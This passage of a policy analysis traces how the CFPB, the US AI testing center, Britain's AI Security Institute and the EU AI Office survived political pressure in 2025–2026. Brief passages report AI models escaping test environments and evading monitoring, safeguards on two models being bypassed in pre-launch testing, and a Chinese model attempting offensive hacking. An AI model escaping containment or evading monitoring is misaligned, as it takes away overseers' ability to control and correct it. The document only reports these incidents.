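| Examinations of financial firms | 200 completed in 2024 | 64 planned for 2026 |
| Monitoring reviews between examinations | 559 in 2024 | None from February 2025 to January 2026 |
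| Monthly spending on staff travel | About $500,000 | About $2,500 from March to September 2025 |
| Complaints received in a month | About 534,700 in January 2025 | About 897,000 in June 2026 |

Examinations fell by about two-thirds, while staff numbers fell by about a third. The bureau paused 80 investigations, and in the year after the stop-work orders it opened only two new ones and dropped 18 lawsuits. It settled two older cases for penalties of one dollar each. Its examiners now have to read a "humility pledge" to each firm before examining it.

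The Federal Reserve OIG concluded that the workforce cuts had a limited effect on operations because courts stopped most of them. That finding covers only the dismissals and planned layoffs, and it is compatible with the description in AP's *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson to be agency's next permanent* (2026) of a bureau largely inoperable since early 2025. For part of that time, employees were at work or on paid leave but were allowed to do little. In one two-week period in February 2025, they recorded paid leave equivalent to 1,447 full-time employees.

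The law plainly requires some of the work that continued. The bureau cancelled the contract for its complaints call center on 11 February 2025 but reversed the decision a day later, and most of its complaint handling resumed in early March. Dodd-Frank requires the bureau to handle complaints but doesn't specify how many banks it must examine, so this is roughly the pattern to expect if the statute kept the work going.

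### Popular support and organised support

The bureau has polled well for most of its life. Americans for Financial Reform and the Center for Responsible Lending, which also campaigns for the bureau, commissioned a series of polls in which large majorities of voters supported it, including many Republicans. The pollsters usually described the bureau's work before asking for an opinion, so the results are better evidence that people like the idea of such an agency than that they would notice if it closed.

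Republican voters' approval had little effect on Republican legislators. Two of the party's 52 senators voted to keep the arbitration rule in 2017. Only one of 53 voted to keep the overdraft rule in 2025, although limits on bank fees are among the most popular kinds of regulation.

Many people also use the bureau. It received almost 900,000 complaints in June 2026 alone, and according to Warren's statement it has returned more than $21 billion to consumers. But someone who gets a refund or has a credit report corrected has no further stake in the bureau, much as a company had little stake in the Advanced Technology Program once its project was over. The bureau's system automatically forwards most complaints to the companies, so some people may credit the company with fixing the problem. When Vought shut the headquarters in February 2025, a few hundred people rallied outside.

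The organised defence came from a much smaller set of groups with lawyers and staff. In a statement titled *Trump Administration Concocts New Plan to Disable CFPB*, the National Consumer Law Center warned that the 2026 plan would reduce the bureau to "an empty shell". The center was also a plaintiff in the union's lawsuit.

Some businesses defended particular parts of the bureau's work. In October 2024 the bureau issued a rule that let people transfer their bank data to other companies free of charge. Banks sued to block it, and in May 2025 the bureau told the court it no longer wanted to defend the rule. The Financial Technology Association, whose members include online lenders and payment companies that rely on such data, got the court's permission to defend it. Two months later the bureau, which had asked the judge to strike the rule down, said it would rewrite it instead. Mortgage lenders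 have a similar interest in the bureau's data, because federal rules define expensive mortgages using its weekly table of average loan rates.

These companies acted within months of a threat, faster than any group of borrowers did. None of them needed the bureau to have 1,700 employees or to investigate anybody, so they had little reason to join the fight over staffing.

### Whether age made the difference

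One explanation for the bureau's survival is that, over fifteen years, it gained defenders strong enough to delay its destruction. The delay helped the bureau, since the 2025 plan would have left it with 207 employees and the 2026 plan would have left it with 556. The administration also went from trying to shut the bureau down to nominating someone who wouldn't endorse abolishing it. Some of the bureau's support could develop only after it was created, because the union represents its staff and the mortgage industry depends on its rules.

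But the bureau's age seems to have contributed very little. The NAACP, the National Consumer Law Center and the staff union are all decades older than the bureau, and the union was representing its staff within a few years of its opening. If a president had tried to empty the bureau when it was five, much the same plaintiffs could have brought much the same case. Its defenders also did not become more successful in Congress over time. They lost the arbitration rule by a single vote when the bureau was seven. When it was fourteen, they lost the overdraft rule by four votes, and Congress cut the bureau's funding cap by almost half. These are only a few examples, and the Republican Party changed a good deal in between, but they give no sign that the constituency was growing stronger.

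The other explanation is that the statute and the courts protected the bureau, while its defenders supplied the plaintiffs. This fits the events of 2025 and 2026 much better. The orders that stopped the layoffs relied on the bureau's statutory duties, and Johnson cited the statute when he declined to support abolition. Vought had no comparable difficulty cutting work that the statute left to his discretion.

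Supplying the plaintiffs was still a substantial contribution, because courts hear cases only from parties with standing, meaning those who have been harmed in a way that entitles them to sue. Nineteen states and the District of Columbia also sued over the dismissal of probationary employees, at the bureau and 20 other agencies. They won at first, but in September 2025 an appeals court ruled that they lacked standing. Employees who were about to lose their jobs, and groups that relied on the bureau's services, had a stronger claim to it.

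A statute and suitable plaintiffs were not always enough to protect an agency. USAID had both, and its unions sued in the same month as the bureau's, but a different judge in the same Washington court let its layoffs go ahead. He thought the employees probably had to take their complaints to the federal employment bodies first. Two of the three appeals judges who heard the bureau's case in August 2025, both Trump appointees, reasoned in much the same way. The full court, where Democratic presidents had appointed seven of the eleven judges, kept the injunction in force. The bureau therefore survived as a working agency partly because of which judges heard its case, a factor unrelated to its age or how much support it had.

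The bureau's legal protection was also strongest on the day it opened. The Supreme Court took away the director's job security when the bureau was nine years old, and Congress lowered its funding cap when it was almost fifteen. An agency that relies on its statute for protection can become easier to attack as it ages, unless it gains defenders fast enough to make up for the protections that the courts and Congress remove.

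## The US AI center since 2023

In November 2023, the Commerce Department set up the body within NIST that tests AI models for the US government, and has since renamed it twice. No law sets out its duties, whereas Congress wrote the CFPB's duties into law a year before that bureau opened.

The US AI center's history tests the last premise in the common argument, that AI bodies are like other regulators and testing bodies. The center issues no rules and can't make a company hand over a model or delay a release, so it most resembles bodies that only produce evidence, such as the Office of Technology Assessment. Few people tend to miss such bodies when they are gone. If the premise is right, the center should have had hardly any organised defenders in its first years. More than 60 organisations had backed it before it was a year old, but they have not been able to protect much.

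### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute, which would carry out part of the order. Its job was to test the most capable models for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons. Companies took part voluntarily. Congress never voted on creating the institute, though in March 2024 it let NIST spend up to $10 million on it. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on 29 August 2024 to give the institute access to their models, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project.

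President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The institute stayed open because the Commerce Department had created it by its own decision, which it did not reverse. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

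The new administration also found a use for the center, which Biden's officials had set up to make AI safer. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the center to study Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of whether they repeated Communist Party talking points (Khanna 2026). The center published an assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September, and another in May 2026. These assessments gave American businesses reasons to avoid Chinese software.

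The center's position worsened in April 2026, when the administration removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government, and Khanna writes that many people blamed his removal on hostility to the company. Chris Fall replaced him.

In early May the center announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then deleted the announcement a few days later. The White House asked for the deletion because it thought the agreements would conflict with a coming executive order, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. A source told Axios that the center's staff got no explanation (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026).

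This grew out of a contest over who should test AI. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a three-way fight between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials who sided with the industry. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process to measure how well AI models can hack.

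A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to stop publishing its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which also mentioned officials who thought the order gave a new group tasks that the center was already doing.

The center was renamed a second time because Trump told agencies on 29 September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). By mid-October senators were using the center's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now also titled *Super intelligence*.

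### Who defended it, and when

In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofit groups signed a letter asking the leaders of Congress to make the institute permanent before the end of the year. The signatories included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the institute was about to test. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, organised the letter with Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Committees in both chambers had approved bills that summer and autumn to authorise the institute, but none became law before the session ended.

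In February 2025, NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. The institute was little more than a year old, so many of its staff were recent hires. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, warned that such cuts would badly damage the government's ability to research AI safety. The institute's renaming that June seems to have drawn more commentary than opposition, perhaps because its testing continued.

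OpenAI published the most detailed case for the center, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, the day of Trump's order. The company asked Congress to make the center permanent and give it its own legal authority, enough money and faster ways to hire. OpenAI also wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks, so it had a commercial reason to want a credible national body. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) noted that the company wanted the civilian center to do evaluations that the White House was handing to the NSA.

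OpenAI's proposal would eventually require the most capable models to go through the center before release, but the center could only recommend changes, not block a release. If the center missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI was asking Congress to fund the center adequately, but under these terms it would lose very little time if Congress didn't.

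Legislators began to object within weeks of the publishing halt. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, valued the center's public comparisons of American and Chinese models. On 26 June he asked two White House officials to let the center keep working and to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). One of them was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the Journal had named among the officials behind the halt.

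Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August, asking why the White House had forced out two directors, why the center had taken down its agreements and why officials had blocked its reports. He requested answers by 1 September. He complained mainly that the center had stopped publishing findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

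This was a letter from one member of the minority, sent seven weeks after Budd had written, though news coverage later described it as when Congress began asking questions.

On 13 October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to make sure the center had the budget and technical expertise to keep up with new models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* includes this request in a wider plan for standards, testing and cyber defence.

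| Date | Age of the center | Who acted | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Nearly 1 year | More than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits | A permanent legal basis |
| February 2025 | 1 year 3 months | AI safety advocates | No mass dismissals |
| 2 June 2026 | 2 years 7 months | OpenAI | A statute, more money and easier hiring |
| 25 June 2026 | Nearly 2 years 8 months | House Science Committee, unanimously | A statute and $20 million a year |
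| 26 June 2026 | Nearly 2 years 8 months | Senator Budd | Permission to publish |
| 13 August 2026 | 2 years 9 months | Representative Khanna | Reasons for the dismissals and blocked reports |
| 13 October 2026 | 2 years 11 months | Senators Cantwell and Rounds | Budget and expertise |

The AI center gained defenders quickly for a body that only produces evidence. The health research agency took ten years to win its first clear vote of confidence from Congress. The firms that the AI center tests supported it almost from the start, because they preferred it to state rules or testing by an intelligence agency. To that extent, AI bodies are unlike other testing bodies.

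But some of these defenders belonged at least partly to the coalition that created the institute. Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, before the institute existed, and helped shape the system it became part of. Budd is the clearest case of a defender gained later. He supported the center for its work on Chinese models, a task the Trump administration had given it.

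The defenders have also achieved little so far. Their one possible success came in July 2026, when NIST's website carried a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute despite the publishing halt. The assessment found that safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop the model from attempting offensive hacking. Its release did not lead to regular publication, and although Budd's letter might have helped, the involvement of a foreign partner is at least as good an explanation.

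### The center in late 2026

By November 2026 the center had a budget of $10 million a year, no permanent director and no recent public reports except the July assessment. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, puts the center's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Fall had resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official said his appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). More than three months later, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still running the center as well as the rest of the institute.

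Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration had also recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes, and that politics could affect decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, said the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such policy.

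Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. This is plausible, as an official with access to Trump may be able to do more for a $10 million unit than a dozen letters from Congress. But the critics have more evidence, because the White House had already removed a director, taken down an announcement and stopped the center's reports in the preceding months. Even if the optimists are right, a supporter in the White House is not a protective constituency, since that support would end when the official left the job or lost interest in the subject.

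Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center still evaluates frontier models and has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment research at OpenAI. The problem, according to Transformer, is that neither the companies nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to listen to the center.

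The CFPB lost a third of its staff, while the AI center has mainly lost its audience. That may be just as serious for a body whose only power is to tell people what it has found. It also removes one way of attracting defenders, since researchers and businesses can't come to rely on reports they never see.

### Bills and budgets

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the center in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that amount insufficient. He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire, then withdrew both.

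Obernolte said it wasn't yet possible to know how much money the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the amount before the bill went further and warned against setting one that might hurt the bill's chances (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

The vote is good evidence that no party wants the center closed, but weaker evidence that members would defend it, because they gave up nothing by supporting the bill and the committee postponed the debate over funding. The committee had approved a similar bill in September 2024, but it went no further. Unless both chambers pass the new bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

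Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also included the center in a larger draft law that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). This gives companies that want to escape state rules a reason to support the center, but lawmakers who want to keep those rules now have a reason to vote against the whole package.

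An authorisation only permits spending; the money comes from annual funding laws. Congress has used these laws to protect NIST more than the center. For 2026 it rejected a proposed $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work and gave NIST $1.847 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. In the accompanying instructions, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress called for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for the center. Because the center's figure was only a maximum, the department could have spent much less on it and still followed the instructions.

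The center's prospects for 2027 are mixed. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI, quantum science and weather among the fields of research the committee wants NIST and other agencies to pursue. NIST could do the AI research in many of its laboratories, not only at the center. The House bill would give the Commerce Department $981 million less than in 2026, and House Appropriations Committee Democrats say it would also cut NIST's funding.

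A new House caucus could eventually take up the center's cause. The bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus began on 19 November 2026 with 26 members, seven of them Republicans. Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, reports that its leaders want to propose AI safety laws and have developers and experts brief members quickly after security incidents. A caucus can't pass a bill or approve a budget, but its membership helps the center's supporters identify colleagues to approach.

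### Two renamings and the coding rule

Whether the center has already ended depends on how researchers define the end of an agency. Under Lewis's rule, a new name alone doesn't end one. In June 2025 the center's name changed and its stated purpose shifted from safety towards standards and competition with China. But it stayed inside NIST and continued to test American models under voluntary agreements, so Lewis would probably have recorded one continuous agency.

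The 2026 renaming is an easier case. The order changed terminology across the government, and the center stayed in NIST and kept its acting director. The informal link to the White House might count as an organisational change, but it did not give the center a new function.

Some of the studies that Kuipers and colleagues reviewed count a new name alone as a termination. By that rule, the department has ended the AI body twice, at 19 months and again about 16 months later, and the present one is about two months old. A data set built this way would show two agencies terminated very young, although the testing continued throughout. It would also restart the center's age at zero each time, so the center would never seem to reach the middle years, when the risk of termination is higher.

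### Where the center stands on the age curve

If the center has been one agency since November 2023, it is now three years old. In Carpenter and Lewis's most flexible model, the risk of termination had early peaks in years 2 and 5. The center's second year, from late 2024 to late 2025, included the change of president, the threatened staff cuts and the first renaming. Its fifth year ends in November 2028, the month of the next presidential election.

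On Carpenter and Lewis's fitted curve, an agency's risk of closing is about 6% a year at age three. An agency that reaches that age has, on the same curve, a 12% chance of closing by age five and a 35% chance of closing by age ten, which the center would reach in late 2033. So an average agency in this position would probably survive to age ten.

The center differs from the average agency in ways that mostly raise its risk of closing. A department created it without a statute, and agencies that began that way had about twice the yearly risk of those that began with one. If the center's yearly risk were 3% instead of 6%, its chance of closing by late 2033 would be about 19% instead of 35%.

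Passing Obernolte's bill might not produce the full reduction. The ratio compares agencies by how they began, so it doesn't measure what happens to one that gains a statute later. The law's effect would also depend on the duties it assigned. The CFPB's defenders stopped mass layoffs by pointing to work that Dodd-Frank required. Anyone suing on behalf of the AI center today would have no comparable list of duties to show a judge, and a law that only said the center existed wouldn't help them much.

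### What changes in January 2027

Since January 2025 the center has faced two of the political conditions that Carpenter and Lewis linked to higher risk. The president is from a different party than the president in office when the center began (a ratio of 1.62), and one party controls both Congress and the presidency (1.65). Together these conditions multiply the risk by about 2.7. The higher ratio for a full party reversal doesn't apply, because Republicans already held the House in 2023.

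Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, so divided government returns in January. That removes the second condition and lowers the estimated risk of closure by about two-fifths. For example, a 12% chance of closure over the next two years under Republican control would fall to about 7%.

Divided government protects many agencies because the president and Congress must agree to abolish them. It probably protects the AI center less, because closing the center does not require that agreement. The secretary who renamed it could presumably dissolve it in much the same way.

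A Democratic majority will have other ways to defend the center, though. In October 2026 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her letter set a deadline of 6 November (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). The department can ignore a member of the minority without much consequence. But from January her party will run the committee and be able to issue subpoenas, so the administration is much more likely to have to explain the publishing halt in public, which may be enough to end it.

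Congress could also attach conditions to the department's money, such as a minimum budget for the center or an order to publish. But the president would have to sign such a law, and the department delayed contracts when Congress did something similar for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership in 2026.

### How far the old ratios apply

These ratios all come from agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and are only a rough guide. The party estimates rest on very little experience of unified Republican government. Administrations in those decades also mostly asked Congress to close unwanted agencies or reorganised them. The second Trump administration has often left agencies legally open but cut what they do, so a termination ratio doesn't measure the danger the center has actually faced.

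The center is also unusually small. In van Witteloostuijn and colleagues' study, the smallest independent agencies ran a much higher risk of termination than the others, but it isn't clear that this applies to a unit inside a bureau. The center can share NIST's buildings, lawyers and payroll, so it costs less to keep open than a separate agency of the same size. Sharing them also makes the center cheap to merge into another part of NIST.

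Demand for the center's work could also change much faster than it did for most agencies in the data. In 2024 the case for government testing rested mainly on what future models might do. By late 2026 Cantwell and Rounds could cite tens of thousands of incidents, all under examination by companies and researchers, in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions. A few months of such incidents could affect the center's prospects more than another five years of existence. They could also lead Congress to replace the center with a larger body, which the data would count as a termination even if every supporter of AI testing welcomed it.

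### Support for AI safety and support for the center

Support for AI safety grew quickly in 2026 and played some part in the elections. According to Transformer's November analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and those backed by the AI industry did poorly, although AI seemed to decide few contests. Some of the people behind the 2024 letter to Congress defending the center can now also spend money on elections, because Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, co-founded Public First, a network of campaign groups that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

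But candidates mostly talked about other issues. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* lists job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. The center doesn't work on jobs or electricity, and protecting children has never been its main task, so new members of Congress could keep their promises on these issues without knowing about the center.

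Organisations can call for AI safety policy without supporting the center. After the election, the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Congress could do that through the center, the NSA, private auditors or a new regulator. Even people who defend the center by name often support alternatives to it. Budd wanted it to work alongside the NSA, Cantwell and Rounds wanted the Energy Department's laboratories and private firms to test models too, and OpenAI wanted certified outside assessors.

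These are sensible positions on how to test AI, but they mean many supporters would accept losing the center if another body did the work. The government's commitment to testing AI now looks fairly secure, but the center's role in it is less secure because its rivals inside the government have far larger budgets and closer ties to the president.

The center has a protective constituency by the definition used for other agencies, since companies, advocacy groups and legislators from both parties have put some effort into protecting it. But their support is weak. Nearly everything they have done has been a letter, a policy paper or a vote that required no sacrifice, and no legislator is known to have held up a nomination or a funding bill over the center's treatment. Supporters' next chance to go further is the 2027 funding law. If they got "up to $10 million" changed to "no less than $10 million",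 they would for the first time have won the center something the department couldn't quietly take away.

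## AI bodies in Britain, the European Union and New York

Britain and the United States each announced an AI testing body in the same week of November 2023. Neither body has a basis in statute, and neither can make a company hand over a model. But the British institute gets far more money than the American one, and the latest of the three prime ministers it has worked under has promised it more. The European AI Office, founded a few months later, has duties set by law, and a new office in New York will too. Comparing these bodies may show whether an agency's design affects how soon it gains defenders or how much it needs them.

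### Britain's institute under three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute is part of a government department and has no legal existence of its own, so ministers could close or merge it without asking Parliament.

Labour won the general election of July 2024, when the institute was eight months old. The new government soon shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that Sunak's government had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, but it kept the institute. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, and in November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would make the institute an arm's-length public body. The institute needed no outside defenders during this first change of party because the new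 ministers already liked it.

In February 2025 Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. He argued in a statement to Parliament that Britain could not get the economic benefits of AI without reducing its risks (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the new remit left out bias. The change probably made the AI Security Institute more useful to security ministers, but it gave groups that campaign against discrimination less reason to defend the institute.

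Andy Burnham, also Labour, became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and immediately abolished the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created in 2023. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

Two days before Burnham took office, the trade association techUK and the lobby group Startup Coalition published an open letter against the plan to close the department (The Stack, *UK tech industry pleads don't do it to rumours of DSIT's demise*, 2026). Dunlop later argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, that the department had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up. The three-year-old department closed despite this criticism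 and organised business support. The institute inside it survived without a comparable campaign.

The institute's survival doesn't fit neatly with James and colleagues' finding that British ministers tend to abolish agencies their predecessors created. In under three years, the governing party changed once, the prime minister twice and the responsible minister several times, with heavy media coverage of the institute throughout. But James and colleagues studied executive agencies, and the institute isn't one. One surviving body also doesn't disprove a finding about averages. DSIT's fate is closer to the pattern they found, although departments fall outside their data too.

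Burnham also told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November 2026 that Sunak deserved credit for establishing the institute, which he called "a global asset", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A Conservative prime minister created the institute and two Labour ones have kept it, so neither main party has much reason to treat it as the other's project.

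### Money and a patron

The institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, judging by the comparison with the US center that ABC News published. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is about twice the institute's annual budget, but the annual increase depends on how many years the money covers, and would be £40 million if it covered three.

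The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with a combined total of up to £200 million in model credits. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, while the institute tests models for dangerous abilities, but the two will compete for some of the same experts and ministerial attention.

The prime minister has also given the institute new work. It is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The institute's leaders can evidently make their own case to the prime minister. Its two directors wrote to him the day before his appearance, warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and he read parts of the letter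 to the MPs. One of the directors, Henry de Zoete, had been Sunak's adviser on AI.

None of this amounts to a constituency that would defend the institute. Burnham is Britain's seventh prime minister in ten years, according to The Stack's report on DSIT, so the institute may need another patron before long. His reorganisation also left it unclear who was responsible for what. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) reported doubts about how much of AI policy the AI minister would oversee. Four months later, the web page carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still described the institute as part of the abolished department.

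### Seventeen days without new American models

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked American AI companies not to give the institute new models until US agencies had finished their own reviews. This was the institute's first serious setback. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

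The White House then reversed its decision. The institute had gone 17 days without access, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, took the reversal as a sign that the Trump administration had softened towards international work on AI safety.

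The institute lost capacity because it depends on companies' goodwill, and those companies had more to fear from their own government than from Britain's. Nobody in Britain had threatened the institute's budget or existence. The British government may have helped bring about the reversal, but the White House made the decision. Outside supporters could have done little, since no law required the companies to cooperate and so there was nothing to enforce in court.

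### Who speaks for the British institute

The public has shown almost no interest in Britain's AI Security Institute. In May 2025 someone opened a petition to Parliament asking for a law that would let the institute evaluate models before companies released them in Britain. Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) recorded 15 signatures while the petition was still open and projected 84 by the closing date. A petition to ban generative AI from creative work had 3,199 signatures at the same point.

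Politicians and campaigners have done more to support the institute. In December 2025 MPs debated AI safety, and Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) records a call for "a strengthened statutory remit" for the institute. PauseAI UK (2026), which wants developers to pause work on the most advanced models, says it helped organise the debate. It also coordinated a letter from more than 60 politicians, but the letter was about companies' safety commitments, not the institute.

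The best evidence of support is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published in November 2026. The committee of seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat MPs called the institute's work invaluable and said that the government must protect the institute's access to talent and the voluntary cooperation it relies on. The MPs had reason to worry about cooperation, because the White House had made its request less than two months earlier. However, praising a popular institute is easy for a committee, and no MP has yet had to choose between defending it and voting for something else.

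Companies that check AI systems could become defenders too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a group of think tanks and firms that has grown up around the institute and Sunak's 2023 AI summit, and credit it with 12,500 jobs. That figure comes from a government estimate for the British AI assurance industry, published when the institute was about a year old, so the institute can't have created most of the jobs. Two of the organisations they name, Faculty and the Centre for the Governance of AI, are older than the institute.

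Under one proposal, the institute would help set the requirements for firms that check AI used in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could then certify the firms that met them. Certified firms would have a stake in the requirements, as makers of catalytic converters had in the Clean Air Act. But the plan would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit.

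The institute's software is less likely to win it defenders. Institutes in several other countries use Inspect, its tool for evaluating models, but the code is open source, so they could keep using and changing it even if Britain closed the institute.

### Attempts to give it a statute

Kyle's 2024 promise has not become law. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That December, an MP in the AI safety debate complained that the government would not introduce an AI bill that session. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill* argued for establishing the institute in law, with power to regulate the most advanced models.

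By June 2026 the demands had gone further, and a member of the House of Lords asked for a law that would let the institute delay or prevent the launch of models whose safeguards it had bypassed. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports the peer's claim that the institute had found ways around the safeguards on two Anthropic models before their launch, and that the company had released one anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models.

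One bill on advanced AI did reach Parliament that autumn, a proposal to ban the development of superintelligent AI. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law. The government refused to support this one but was considering narrower measures, according to Figueiredo (2026), *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

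Statutory access to models might have prevented the 17-day gap, since a company would have had to weigh the White House's request against a British legal duty. The committee of MPs wants the government to legislate for such access, but it also points out that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then launch there later or not at all.

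A power to block launches would also change who supports the institute. At present it can embarrass a company but can't stop a launch, so companies have little reason to oppose it. A veto would make it a regulator, and it would then face the organised opponents that Wilson's account predicts. The veto wouldn't necessarily make the institute's future more secure, even if the supporters asking for it are right that the institute needs it to reduce risk.

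### The European AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in early 2024 inside its department for digital policy. The office took over much of an existing directorate, including its head, Lucilla Sioli, so it began with experienced staff and contacts. The Commission planned for about 140 staff, and the office had more than 125 by 2025.

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and requires it to assign that work to the AI Office. The Commission has enforcement powers that the British institute lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a model's developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one.

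The act protects these duties better than the office itself. It defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, and any reference to the office means the Commission. The Commission could therefore break up the office and give the work to other officials without amending the act. If the Commission stopped doing the work, the European Parliament or a member government could sue it in the EU's court for failing to act. But the act doesn't set how many models the office must examine, so the office's leaders have the same kind of discretion that Vought used at the CFPB.

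Opponents have so far attacked the EU's AI Act more than its AI Office. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the act. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a delay.

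The Commission's proposal would also have given the office more power by putting it in charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within the largest online platforms. Lobbying over the act is a poor measure of how secure the office is, because a law can be weakened while the body that administers it gains work.

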